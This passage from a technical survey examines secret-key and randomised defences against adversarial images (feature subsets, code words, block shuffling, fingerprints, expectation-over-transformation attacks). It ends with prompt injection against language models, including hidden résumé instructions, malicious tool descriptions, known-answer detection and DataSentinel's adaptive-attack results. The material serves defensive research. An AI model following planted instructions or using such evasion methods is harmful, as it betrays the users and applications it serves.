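A small example shows why this attack becomes less effective. Suppose a detector adds up six features and flags an image if the total is above zero. An edited image has the values 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 7. The attacker lowers each value by 1.2, giving 1.8, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −1.2 and −1.2. The total is now −0.2, so the full detector accepts the image. A detector that uses only the first three features gets a total of 2.4 and still flags it. Of the 20 possible detectors that use three of the six features, all would have flagged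 the image before the attack, and 10 still do.

The attacker can respond with a larger change. Lowering each value by 2.1 fools all 20 detectors, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender uses.

Chen and colleagues analyse the same effect with a statistical model. In its simplest version, the features are independent and equally variable. Let z be the full detector's margin, measured in standard deviations, and let η be the share of the full detector's information that the subset keeps, which is k/n if all n features are equally useful. The number α says how far the attacker goes, with α = 1 just reaching the full detector's boundary. Without an attack, the secret detector has a margin of z√η. Under attack, its margin is

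zη(1 − α) / √(η + α²η² − 2αη²)

At a margin of zero, the detector misses half of the attacked images, and at a negative margin it misses more. With z = 4 and a secret subset of 30 of 300 features (η = 0.1), the margin without an attack is 1.26, and the detector misses about 10% of edited images. An attacker who goes 20% further than necessary (α = 1.2) lowers the margin to −0.27, and the detector misses 60%. At α = 2, it misses 90%.

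Real features are correlated, which helps the defender because the best direction of change for the full set is then no longer the best for the subset. In simulations with small subsets, the two directions were sometimes almost perpendicular, so moving further in the full set's direction achieved little.

### How well the secret subset worked

The table gives results for 20 secret features when the attacker changes the image's pixels. The results under attack are a range because they depend on how far past the full detector's boundary the attacker went.

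| Edit | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast (histogram equalisation) | 1.3% | 36–55% |
| Smoothing (3 × 3 median filter) | 0% | 29–59% |

Using a secret subset reduces accuracy very little, and false alarms stayed near zero even with 10 features. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker's chance of success falls from nearly 1 to less than 0.4, which may be enough to deter someone who cannot risk failure. However, that figure applies to an attacker who stops as soon as the full detector accepts the image. Going further required little extra change to the image. For the contrast edit, the reported image quality implies that the typical change per pixel rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. The figures are also averages over 100 random subsets, and a defender who keeps one subset may have drawn a weak one.

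Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training made the detector considerably more secure, as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues tested this version less thoroughly against attacks on pixels, partly because altering a single image took about two hours.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who plans for the defence by training 50 or 100 detectors on random subsets and attacking their average. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector, and somewhat less well for median filtering, which they take as confirmation that the defence is sound. But the attack improved as the number of detectors grew, and they tested no more than 100. They left other strategies, such as attacking the k most important features, to future work.

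### Counting the keys

The number of ways to choose k features out of N is

N! / (k! (N − k)!)

There are 20 ways to choose three items out of six, and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 out of 686. The second number is roughly half the number of possible 128-bit cipher keys, which is too many to search by trial and error.

With a good cipher, decrypting with a key that is wrong in a single bit produces gibberish. The attacker learns nothing from a wrong guess about which key to try next, so the number of keys is a fair measure of how much work an attack takes. Secret feature subsets are different because an attack that gets past one subset can also get past others. Two random subsets of 20 features share no features slightly more than half of the time. Yet one altered image gets past 29–59% of all subsets on average, because the features all measure traces of the same edit.

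An attacker has a 50% chance of guessing a one-bit key and a 25% chance of guessing a two-bit key. Against this attack, the secret subset therefore protects about as well as a key of one or two bits, although writing the subset down would take 127 bits.

### A code word for each class

A defender can also keep the format of the network's output secret. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) give each class a random code word of zeros and ones and train the network to output the code word of the correct class. If the output matches no code word, the detector treats the image as adversarial. For example, the code words might be 10110 for "cat", 01101 for "dog" and 11011 for "fox". An attack designed for an ordinary network might change the output for a cat from 10110 to 10100, which is not a code word, so the detector flags the image.

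Each position in the code divides the classes into two groups. Ten classes allow 2⁹ − 1 = 511 such divisions, so 20-bit code words give more than 10⁵⁴ combinations.

On handwritten digits, the network with secret codes classified 98.62% of normal images correctly, compared with 99.25% for an ordinary network. It detected between 94% and 99% of adversarial examples from three gradient attacks, counting those it labelled correctly as detected. With longer codes, the network detected more attacks but was slightly less accurate.

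All of these adversarial examples came from the ordinary network, so the results show only that such examples transfer poorly to a network with a different kind of output. Zhao and colleagues say they defend against an attacker who knows the algorithm, but they did not test an attack that uses this knowledge. Such an attack seems easy to design. They assume at one point that the attacker knows every layer except the last, where the code words are. The attacker could then change a picture of a 7 until its activations just before the last layer match those of a real 3. The last layer would then output the code word for 3, even if the attacker doesn't know what it is.

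Zhao and colleagues also added heavy random noise to normal digits. Ordinary networks of different designs gave the same label as the original network at least 94% of the time, but the network with secret codes did so only 19% of the time. The researchers see this as a sign that attacks will not transfer, but it could also mean that the detector rejects most images that are merely noisy.

### Scrambling the image with a key

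Several researchers apply a key to the image before it reaches the classifier. They usually aim to label altered images correctly rather than to flag them. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018), the key determines a fixed rearrangement of the pixels, and the defender trains the classifier on rearranged images. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784! possible rearrangements, a number with more than 1,900 digits.

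Taran and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's second requirement and want every classifier, such as the one in each self-driving car, to have its own key. They concede that an attacker who can see the rearranged image will easily find the key, so the device has to hide its internal values. They also assume that the attacker cannot train a "bypass" around the secret step.

Rearranging a whole image destroys the shapes in it. AprilPyone and Kiya tested this method on larger datasets in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), and the classifier labelled 65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 10% of ImageNet photographs. They therefore divide the image into small blocks and make the same secret change in each block. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) introduced the simplest version, which shuffles the values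 within a block. AprilPyone and Kiya added "bit flipping", which inverts half of the values, as in a photographic negative, and a version that encrypts half of them.

A block of 4 × 4 pixels with three colour channels has 48 values. There are 48! (about 10⁶¹) ways to shuffle them and 32 trillion ways to choose half of them. With blocks of this size, accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.5% to between 91.8% and 93.4%. A standard gradient attack (PGD) with a guessed key fooled the classifier less than 5% of the time.

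Larger blocks allow far more keys, but they did not make bit flipping more secure. The table shows how often the same attack succeeded with a wrong key.

| Block size in pixels | Possible keys | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 9.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 4 × 10⁵⁶ | 84.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 10²²⁹ | 99.0% |

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can also improve a guess at the key step by step. AprilPyone and Kiya started with a random key, swapped two of its entries and kept the swap if the classifier became more accurate on a batch of 128 images. They tried every pair of entries ten times, about 11,000 trials in all. With the resulting key, attacks on bit flipping (4 × 4 blocks) succeeded 78% of the time. A partly correct key produces a partly correct image, so the attacker can tell from the classifier's accuracy whether the last swap helped.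 The same search gave success rates below 4% against shuffling and encryption.

AprilPyone and Kiya reply that this attack requires the weights and that a key found this way works on only one model. But they had earlier assumed that an attacker might have the weights, and had written that nobody could extract the key from the model.

Their tests with queries also leave out attackers who see answers computed with the correct key. The attacker in these tests sends images with a guessed key. But in one of the uses they propose, again in self-driving cars, the system stores the key and applies it to every image. Anyone who can query such a system gets answers based on the correct key and can use them to search for adversarial examples. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) accepts that such attacks are possible against shuffling,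 and proposes a vote among several models with different keys.

### Attacking without the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, built the kind of bypass that Taran and colleagues had assumed to be out of reach. Their attacker has the classifier's weights and training data but not the key. The attacker replaces the secret step with a small new layer h, leaves the classifier f unchanged, and trains h on ordinary images x with correct labels y to minimise

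ℓ(y, f(h(x)))

The classifier works well only on images that have gone through the secret step or something similar, so training h to make the classifier accurate also trains h to work like the secret step. The attacker then has a complete network with no secret part and can run any gradient attack on it.

Against shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks, this attack reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 97% to 0%. The best earlier attacks under one of the two limits on changes had reduced it only to 69%. Shuffling is easy to attack because a single layer can reproduce any rearrangement of a block exactly. The attacker doesn't have to search the 10⁶¹ keys because the weights already contain the information the attack needs.

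Rusu and colleagues also designed their own keyed defence, LINAC, which is harder to imitate. For each image, LINAC trains a small network to output the colour at every position, then gives the classifier the network's internal activations instead of the colours. A secret 64-bit number determines the small network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pixels.

They tried 100,000 wrong keys. The classifier labelled about 30% of normal images correctly with the average wrong key and 57% with the best wrong key. It labelled 93% correctly with the true key, and random guessing would get 10%. They tested each key on only 100 images, so the best result may be largely due to luck, but the average shows that wrong keys still carry some information.

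The table gives the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An image counts as correct only if every attack in the row fails on it.

| Where the attacker made the adversarial examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 93% |
| An ordinary classifier | 82% |
| Ten classifiers with guessed keys | 76% |
| Ten classifiers with guessed keys and a simpler version of LINAC | 51% |
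| All of these and two adversarially trained classifiers | 37% |
| The bypass | 35% |

A designer who stopped after the first two attacks would have reported more than twice the final accuracy. The bypass also classified 95% of normal images correctly, slightly more than the real system did with its key. The key therefore did not stop people without it from using the classifier, though it did make adversarial examples harder to find. Rusu and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim LINAC is robust. LINAC also roughly doubles the computation needed to classify an image.

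### Replacing a key and keeping it from leaking

Of these schemes, Chen and colleagues' detector comes closest to meeting the requirement that a secret be easy to replace. To replace a leaked key, the defender draws new features and trains another SVM on 2,800 images. In the other schemes the key shapes a neural network, so the defender has to retrain the network.

MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, tried to reduce the computation needed for training by adapting an already trained network to images shuffled in blocks. Adapting all the weights took 15 hours on four A100 processors and gave 83.4% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs, compared with 85.1% without the defence. A method called LoRA, which trains fewer than 2% as many parameters, took 20 hours on one processor.

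The keys that took less compute to add were much less secure. MaungMaung and colleagues simulated an attacker who adapts the same public network with a guessed key and uses the resulting model to make adversarial examples.

| Block size in pixels | Accuracy under attack, all weights adapted | Accuracy under attack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 81.5% | 51.6% |
| 8 × 8 | 80.7% | 7.6% |
| 16 × 16 | 79.6% | 0.7% |

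As with bit flipping, the version with the most keys did worst. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA does not fully capture the effect of the key, and plan to improve it. They cite Rusu and colleagues' paper as a way to strengthen keyed defences but report no test of the bypass. Their attacker does not have the defended network's weights, which is a generous assumption for a network that runs on phones and cars. They argue that adversarial examples made on one reverse-engineered device will not work on devices with other keys, but the LoRA results show that they can.

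None of these papers shows that a key resists extraction by queries. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker cannot send queries. An attacker who could might change one feature at a time to see which changes affect the answer, though the features depend on each other and are hard to change separately. Taran and colleagues let the attacker see the label for any image, but both attacks they chose use gradients rather than these labels. Zhao and colleagues keep the code words inside the system, but an attacker who sees which images it accepts can look for adversarial examples without learning the code.

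Replacing a key also doesn't stop attacks that never depended on it. An edited photograph that gets past 40% of all possible secret subsets has about a 40% chance of getting past the next one the defender draws.

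## Detectors that make a new random choice for each input

An attacker who has a copy of a fixed detector can test attacks on it in private. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Fisher, Shahar and Resheff, 2024) points out that a high detection rate then gives little protection. Suppose the detector catches 99.9% of adversarial examples. The attacker makes 3,000 of them, runs the copy on each one and finds about three that pass. Those three will also pass the real detector, so the attacker submits only those, and the defender never sees the failed attempts.

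A secret key prevents this only while the attacker has no copy or good imitation of the keyed detector. Fisher and colleagues instead propose picking a detector at random for each input, from a family so large that the attacker cannot find an input that gets past every member. Even an attacker who has the whole family can't know which detector will check the next image, because the system hasn't picked one yet.

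### Averages of random neurons

Each detector in the family consists of several "neural fingerprints". A fingerprint is a set of 50 neurons drawn at random from the classifier's last layers, and its value for an image is the average activation of those neurons. Fisher and colleagues reason that a classifier's decision depends mainly on a minority of its neurons, and that an attack making the smallest possible change will mostly affect those. The other neurons still carry some information about what the image really shows. If an attacker alters a picture of a snake until the classifier labels it "toucan", many neurons should still respond differently than they would to a picture of a toucan.

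To prepare fingerprints for the label "toucan", the defender records the activations for real toucans and for other images that an attack has altered to get that label. For each random set of neurons, a program calculates the effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average values divided by their standard deviation, and keeps the set if the effect size is large. The program works from stored activations, so it can try a great many sets with little computation.

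When a new image gets the label "toucan", the system draws some of the fingerprints for that label and calculates

Σ log P_clean(Fᵢ) − Σ log P_attack(Fᵢ)

where Fᵢ is the value of fingerprint i, and the two probabilities come from bell curves fitted to the clean and attacked images. A low total means that the values are more typical of attacks, and the system flags the image if the total falls below a threshold.

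At a false positive rate of 1%, one fingerprint with an effect size of 1 catches only about 9% of attacks. If 20 such fingerprints are independent, their combined effect size is √20, or about 4.5, and together they catch about 98%.

Fisher and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet photographs, with 500 clean and 500 attacked images for each label. They used 20 fingerprints at a time and two gradient attacks, PGD and an iterated version of FGSM. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column is for a version that uses only the curves for clean images.

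| Classifier | Attack | Clean and attack curves | Clean curves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | Iterated FGSM | 98.7% | 94.0% |
| Inception V3 | PGD | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| ViT | Iterated FGSM | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| ViT | PGD | 96.5% | 95.0% |

These results don't test the random choice, because the researchers sampled 100,000 fingerprints and used the best 20. A system that draws at random from a large bank would often get weaker ones. Both attacks targeted only the classifier, and the detector had been trained on examples of the same attack it then faced. The table therefore shows how well a good detector does against an attacker who doesn't know about it, whereas the paper's argument is about an attacker who knows everything.

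### Trying the same input again

Suppose an altered image passes a share q of the detectors in the family. A single try succeeds with probability q. If the system draws a new detector each time, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share of detectors the image passes | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
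|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An alarm changes this if the system acts on it. For example, if the system closes the account after the first failure and the attacker can't open another, the chance of success with q = 0.01 stays at 1%. If the attacker has 100 accounts, the chance is 63% again.

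False alarms make it hard to react so strictly. At a false positive rate of 1%, an honest user who sends 100 images also has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The defender could instead close an account after five alarms in 100 images. This would wrongly close the accounts of about 0.3% of honest users who send 100 images. An attacker who submitted the same image repeatedly would have a 4.9% chance of success before the account closed. A patient attacker could stay below the limit by mixing the attempts with harmless images.

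Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage of repeated tries the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They consider an attacker who needs only one success and can keep trying with little effort and no risk. Against this attacker, fresh randomness is worse than a random choice the defender makes once and keeps, because a fixed system that handles an image correctly will do so every time.

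They demonstrated this with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The attacker submitted the same CIFAR-10 image repeatedly. Accuracy kept falling with more attempts when the defence used fresh noise each time, even with 100 copies per vote, but stayed the same when the noise was fixed.

The fixed version has this advantage only if the attacker keeps sending the same image. An attacker with a copy of that detector can search offline for an image that passes, as with any fixed detector. Fresh randomness makes this search less conclusive, but the attacker can still test each candidate image on many detectors from the family and submit the image that passes most often.

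How much a new random choice helps depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Two families of detectors could both catch 99.9% of attacks on average but fail in different ways. In one, every altered image gets past one detector in a thousand, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between images. In the other, one altered image in a thousand gets past every detector and the rest get past none. An attacker who finds such an image offline succeeds on the first try, whichever detector the system picks.

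### Expectation over transformation

Attackers can also increase q directly, by searching for an input that works for the average draw. The standard method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It was developed for images that go through a random transformation before classification, but it applies to any system whose output depends on a random choice. Writing f_r(x) for the output when the random choice is r, and E_r for the average over all choices, the attacker uses

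∇E_r[f_r(x)] = E_r[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f_{rᵢ}(x)

The attacker makes n random choices on their own copy of the system, calculates the gradient for each, and moves the image in the average direction.

Suppose three draws give the gradients (3, −2), (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the attacker wants to increase the output. A small step along (3, −2) increases the output for the first draw, slightly decreases it for the second and has no effect on the third. The average gradient is (2, 1), and a small step in that direction increases the output for all three draws.

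The attacker only has to draw detectors from the same distribution as the defender. If an image passes 990 of 1,000 detectors that the attacker drew, it will probably pass about 99% of those the defender draws later. Keeping each draw secret doesn't prevent this. The defender could try to hide the distribution, but it is part of the design, which Kerckhoffs's principle treats as public.

When q is close to 1, even raising an alarm at the first rejected image offers little protection. An attacker with q = 0.99 has about a 90% chance of getting ten images accepted in a row. An honest user would have the same chance if the false positive rate were 1%.

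### Dropout as a detector

One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017 used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's neurons. Engineers normally use dropout in training, but this detector also used it afterwards, running each image through the network about 30 times with different neurons switched off. Its designers, Feinman and others, expected the label to stay the same across runs for a natural image and to vary for an adversarial example.

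The detector measures this wavering by

U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

where F_r(x) is the list of class probabilities for random choice r. If two runs give a two-class network the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the average squared length is (0.82 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.66. The average of the two lists is (0.7, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.58, so U is 0.08. If both runs give the same probabilities, U is zero. On handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.02 gave fewer than 1% false positives.

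The detector caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when uninformed attackers used Carlini and Wagner's attack. For their first informed attack, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one function, as they had with other detectors. The detector still caught 60% of these attacks, because the measure U is on a different scale from the network's raw scores and no single weight balanced the attacker's goals.

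They then left U out of the attack. They drew several versions of the network, each with a different set of neurons switched off, and looked for an image that all of them gave the same wrong label. If enough versions agree, a new one will probably agree too, and U will be small. This is the same idea as EOT, and it got past the defence 98% of the time.

The attack did have to change the images more. On MNIST, the average distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, it rose nearly fivefold to 1.1, but the changes were still too small to see.

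Carlini and Wagner explain the increase by comparing the attack with transfer, where an image made to fool one network also fools a separately trained one. An image that fools many random versions of a network has to be about as robust as one that transfers, and transfer also requires larger changes. On MNIST, 90% of the images that fooled the dropout defence also fooled a second defended network trained on different data. Increasing the distance by a further 15% raised this to 98%.

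Dropout made an informed attack nearly as difficult as one by someone without the network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. They considered randomisation the most promising direction for research, particularly if someone could also stop adversarial examples from transferring.

### Adding noise and watching the scores

Two years later, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector that adds random noise to the image instead of switching off neurons (*The Odds are Odd*, 2019). They had found that the network's scores for images around an adversarial example usually lean toward the true class. Random noise should therefore move the scores back toward that class, though often not far enough to change the label.

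If the network labels an image "dog", the detector measures how far the "dog" score leads the score for each other class, and how much that lead shrinks on average when it adds noise. It compares each drop with what is normal for that pair of classes. An unusually large drop against any one class, such as "cat", raises an alarm and suggests that the picture really shows a cat.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, which is in effect an EOT attack. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on three CIFAR-10 networks, with false positive rates in brackets.

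| Network | Ordinary attack detected | Informed attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) |
| Seven-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 75.5% (2.8%) |
| Four-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 81.3% (4.1%) |

More than a quarter of the informed attacks on the Wide ResNet evaded the detector, although the paper's introduction says that even an attacker aware of the defence cannot do so. The attacker could probably have identified these attacks in advance. Averaging over a lot of noise makes the detector more accurate, but its result for an image should then hardly change from one run to the next, much like that of a fixed detector. An attacker with a copy could therefore test images on it and submit only those that pass.

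Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later broke it completely in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They noticed that each standard attack produces unusual scores, but in a different way. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for images that the network labels "dog". If the detector flags any image that loses more than 3 points of its lead, it catches the middle three.

| Image | Dog's lead over cat | Lead with noise | Lead lost |
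|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cat altered by PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Cat altered as little as possible | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| Cat altered by PGD, averaged over noise | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Cat altered to copy a real dog's scores | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PGD makes the network far more confident than it would be about a real image of a dog. If an attack instead stops as soon as the label changes, noise can easily change the label back. Averaging over the noise helps PGD produce a label that survives it, but the network's confidence remains abnormal. This explains why the designers' own informed attack did only moderately well.

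Tramèr and colleagues therefore stopped trying to maximise the score for the wrong class. They took a natural image of another class, xₜ, and changed the attacked image x′ to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the list of raw scores. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images on CIFAR-10. A stronger version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because it had to use looser thresholds to avoid extra false alarms. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged their new objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. The changes stayed within the limit of 8 out of 255 that Roth and colleagues had used.

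They conclude that EOT is not enough if the attacker optimizes the wrong objective. A designer who runs EOT on a standard loss and sees the attack fail may have learned only that the loss was unsuitable.

Neural fingerprints may be open to a similar attack. If an attacker can alter an image of a snake until its activations match those of a real toucan, every fingerprint will have a normal value. The match does not have to be perfect, because if each activation is within 0.1 of the toucan's, the average of whichever 50 the system draws will also be within 0.1 of the toucan's average. It is unclear how close an attacker could get with a change too small to see. The random neuron subsets in the amended trapdoor defence did make evasion harder, so fingerprints might too.

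### Random changes before classification

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) compared three defences that randomly alter an image before classifying it. These defences aim to label adversarial examples correctly rather than flag them. One crops and rescales the image at random and averages the predictions for 30 crops. Another classifies many random points close to the image and takes a vote. The paper's own design, Randomized Squeezing, adds noise to every pixel and then simplifies the image by reducing the number of colours or smoothing it.

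They first tested against attackers who had the classifier but did not know about the defence. The table shows how adding noise changed the share of images that Randomized Squeezing labelled correctly, averaged over 11 attacks for CIFAR-10 and nine for ImageNet.

| Dataset and simplification | Attacked images, without noise | Attacked images, with noise | Normal images, without noise | Normal images, with noise |
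|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fewer colours | 20.6% | 49.2% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 77.3% | 78.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet, fewer colours | 30.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 68.1% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 57.0% |

Noise helped a lot when the simplification was weak, but hardly at all when it was already effective. On ImageNet, noise alone scored 67.8% on attacked images and 64% on normal ones, about the same as noise with fewer colours.

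All three defences failed against informed attackers. Sharad and colleagues used EOT for the random steps and BPDA, which approximates missing gradients, for steps such as reducing the number of colours. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the attacks eventually made the classifier assign nearly full confidence to the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

The randomness did slow the attacks. Without it, they needed fewer than 20 steps to raise the wrong label's probability to 0.8. With Randomized Squeezing, they needed about 45 steps to reach 0.6 at the lower noise level and 140 at the higher one. They also had to distort the image more, by over 0.035 at the higher noise level compared with less than 0.02 for the defences without randomness.

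Sharad and colleagues suggest that this may be good enough when the attacker must produce an image in real time or can make only very small changes. The extra steps would barely hinder an attacker who prepares images offline, so for most applications the larger distortion is probably more useful.

### When randomness gives a real advantage

Suppose a defender has two detectors, and the attacker has one image that passes only the first and another that passes only the second. If the defender always uses the same detector, an attacker who knows which one always succeeds. If the defender picks one at random each time, the attacker succeeds half the time. But if the attacker also has a third image that passes both detectors, the random choice gives no protection.

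*Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) shows that, in general, randomising can lower the worst-case loss when several models are equally good and no single input defeats all of them. The EOT attacks succeeded because the random versions of each defence were too similar, so the attacker could find an image that fooled nearly all of them. The defender needs detectors that make different mistakes, and more draws from the same distribution would not have provided them. Fisher and colleagues wanted fingerprints that share few neurons for the same reason.

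Recent theory on "strategic classification" is similarly mixed. This field studies people who change what they submit to get a better decision, such as a loan applicant who moves money between accounts. A defender who may randomise can always choose not to, so the best random classifier is never worse than the best fixed one. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best random classifier is better, and finds that training a random classifier takes a similar amount of data to ordinary training. But the paper notes that regulations may limit random decisions in some areas.

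*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that an opponent who knows only the probabilities of a learner's random choices can still force mistakes. In each of T rounds, the learner announces a distribution over classifiers, the adversary chooses whom to send, and the learner has to classify that person. The paper constructs cases with n candidate rules, one of which is right, where the expected number of mistakes is at least proportional to the smaller of n and √T, however the learner randomises. With 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, n and √T are both 100. These worst cases were built for a proof and do not show how often a real system would fail.

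Lucas and colleagues doubt that unpredictability makes existing random defences work. They built versions of three defences that used the same noise for every image and attacked them with PGD. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies. A defence that cleans up noisy images with an energy-based model also did nearly as well with fixed noise. The protection in these two defences seems to come from voting and cleaning, which don't require a secret.

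The third defence, DiffPure, fits their argument less well. It adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, which usually also removes the attacker's changes. With fresh noise for each image, it classified 88% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when alternating between two. The 21-point loss with fixed noise is large, although Lucas and colleagues emphasise that this version kept most of the protection. Three patterns were enough to match the original, so DiffPure needed very little randomness to get the full benefit.

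*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that if a defender fixes enough random draws in advance and combines the classifier's answers for them, the resulting deterministic classifier will, with high probability, have a loss under attack close to that of the random one. The paper recommends this for critical decisions, where the same input should always get the same label. Fixing the draws also prevents an attacker from getting an image through by resubmitting it until a new draw accepts it.

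## Hidden checks for instructions planted in a language model's input

Many programs use a language model to process text that somebody else wrote, such as emails, web pages or job applications. The program puts its own instruction in front of the text and sends both to the model as a single prompt. The model has no dependable way to tell the program's instruction from the text, so it may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden there, an attack researchers call prompt injection.

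*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hiring manager who asks a model whether an applicant has enough experience with a programming tool. The applicant has added a line to the résumé telling the model to answer yes. If the line is in white letters on a white background, the manager won't see it. Agents, models that can use software tools, may do more damage, for example by forwarding private emails to the attacker.

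To measure such attacks, Liu and colleagues paired a target task, which the application is supposed to do, with an injected task, which the attacker wants done instead. For example, an application might label a message as spam or not spam, while the message contains a hidden instruction to identify the sentiment of another sentence. They used each of seven tasks in both roles and ran five attacks on ten models. Under the strongest attack, agreement between the models' answers and those they gave to the injected task alone averaged 0.78 out of 1. Larger models were generally easier to redirect.

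### A random string as the check

In a 2022 post, Yohei Nakajima described a way to detect injections. The method, known-answer detection, uses a second model as the detector. Before the application's model receives a suspect text, the system gives the detector that text, preceded by an instruction to repeat a random string, such as DGDSGNH, and ignore the text that follows. The text passes if the detector's output contains the string. Otherwise, the detector has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the system flags the text.

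The string seems to be an excellent secret by Carlini and colleagues' standards. The defender can draw a new one for every text without retraining anything, and seven capital letters allow about 8 billion strings, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

In the benchmark, known-answer detection worked well in some cases but missed a large share of injected texts in many others. The method catches an injection only if the injection stops the detector from repeating the string. If the detector repeats it anyway, the text passes, and the application's model may still follow the injected instruction.

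*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a more extreme result, in which known-answer detection missed every malicious tool description. The attacker writes such a description so that an agent will choose that tool over others. A description that makes a tool look attractive may have no effect on a request to repeat a string.

### Training the detector as a game

A model that resists injections makes a poor detector here, because it repeats the string even when the text contains an injection. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the detector to be more vulnerable to injection than an ordinary model. The training simulates a game against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

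Let x be a clean text, x′ a text with an injection, and k the random string. D(x′) is the detector's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that it outputs k when the check comes before x′. The loss is small when the detector is likely to repeat the string. A(x′) is the corresponding loss for the application's model, and it is small when that model is likely to give the answer the attacker wants. The simulated attacker chooses x′ to minimise

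D(x′) + α · A(x′)

so that the text both passes the check and redirects the application. The defender then adjusts the detector to minimise the average of

β · D(x) − D(x′)

which rewards repeating the string for clean texts and failing to repeat it for injected ones. The numbers α and β set the balance, and both were 1 in the main tests.

Suppose the detector repeats the string with probability 0.8 on a clean text and 0.5 on an injected one. The losses are 0.22 and 0.69, and subtracting the second from the first gives the defender's total, −0.47. If training changes the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the losses become 0.01 and 4.61, and the total falls to −4.60.

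Over three rounds, training alternated between 10 steps of improving the attack and 500 steps of adjusting the detector. To save computation, the program let the simulated attacker choose only a short sequence of characters between the ordinary text and the injected instruction. All 500 training examples were requests for a short summary. The whole process took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $0.90 to rent.

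### DataSentinel's reported error rates

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the same seven tasks, with nine existing attacks and 35,700 injected texts. It missed at most 7% of the texts for any combination of attack and task.

They also tested three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew everything about the detector and the application except the random string. Two were handwritten. The third used gradients to adjust the whole text over 50 steps, with a new substitute string at each step, as in expectation over transformation.

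The table compares DataSentinel with known-answer detection by an ordinary model. The ranges cover the different tasks.

| Test | Known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts wrongly flagged | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Strongest existing attack, missed | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Handwritten adaptive attacks, missed | 0–35% | 0% |
| Gradient-based adaptive attack, missed (target and injected tasks differ) | 18–53% | 0–6% |
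| Gradient-based adaptive attack, missed (same task) | 93% | 87% |

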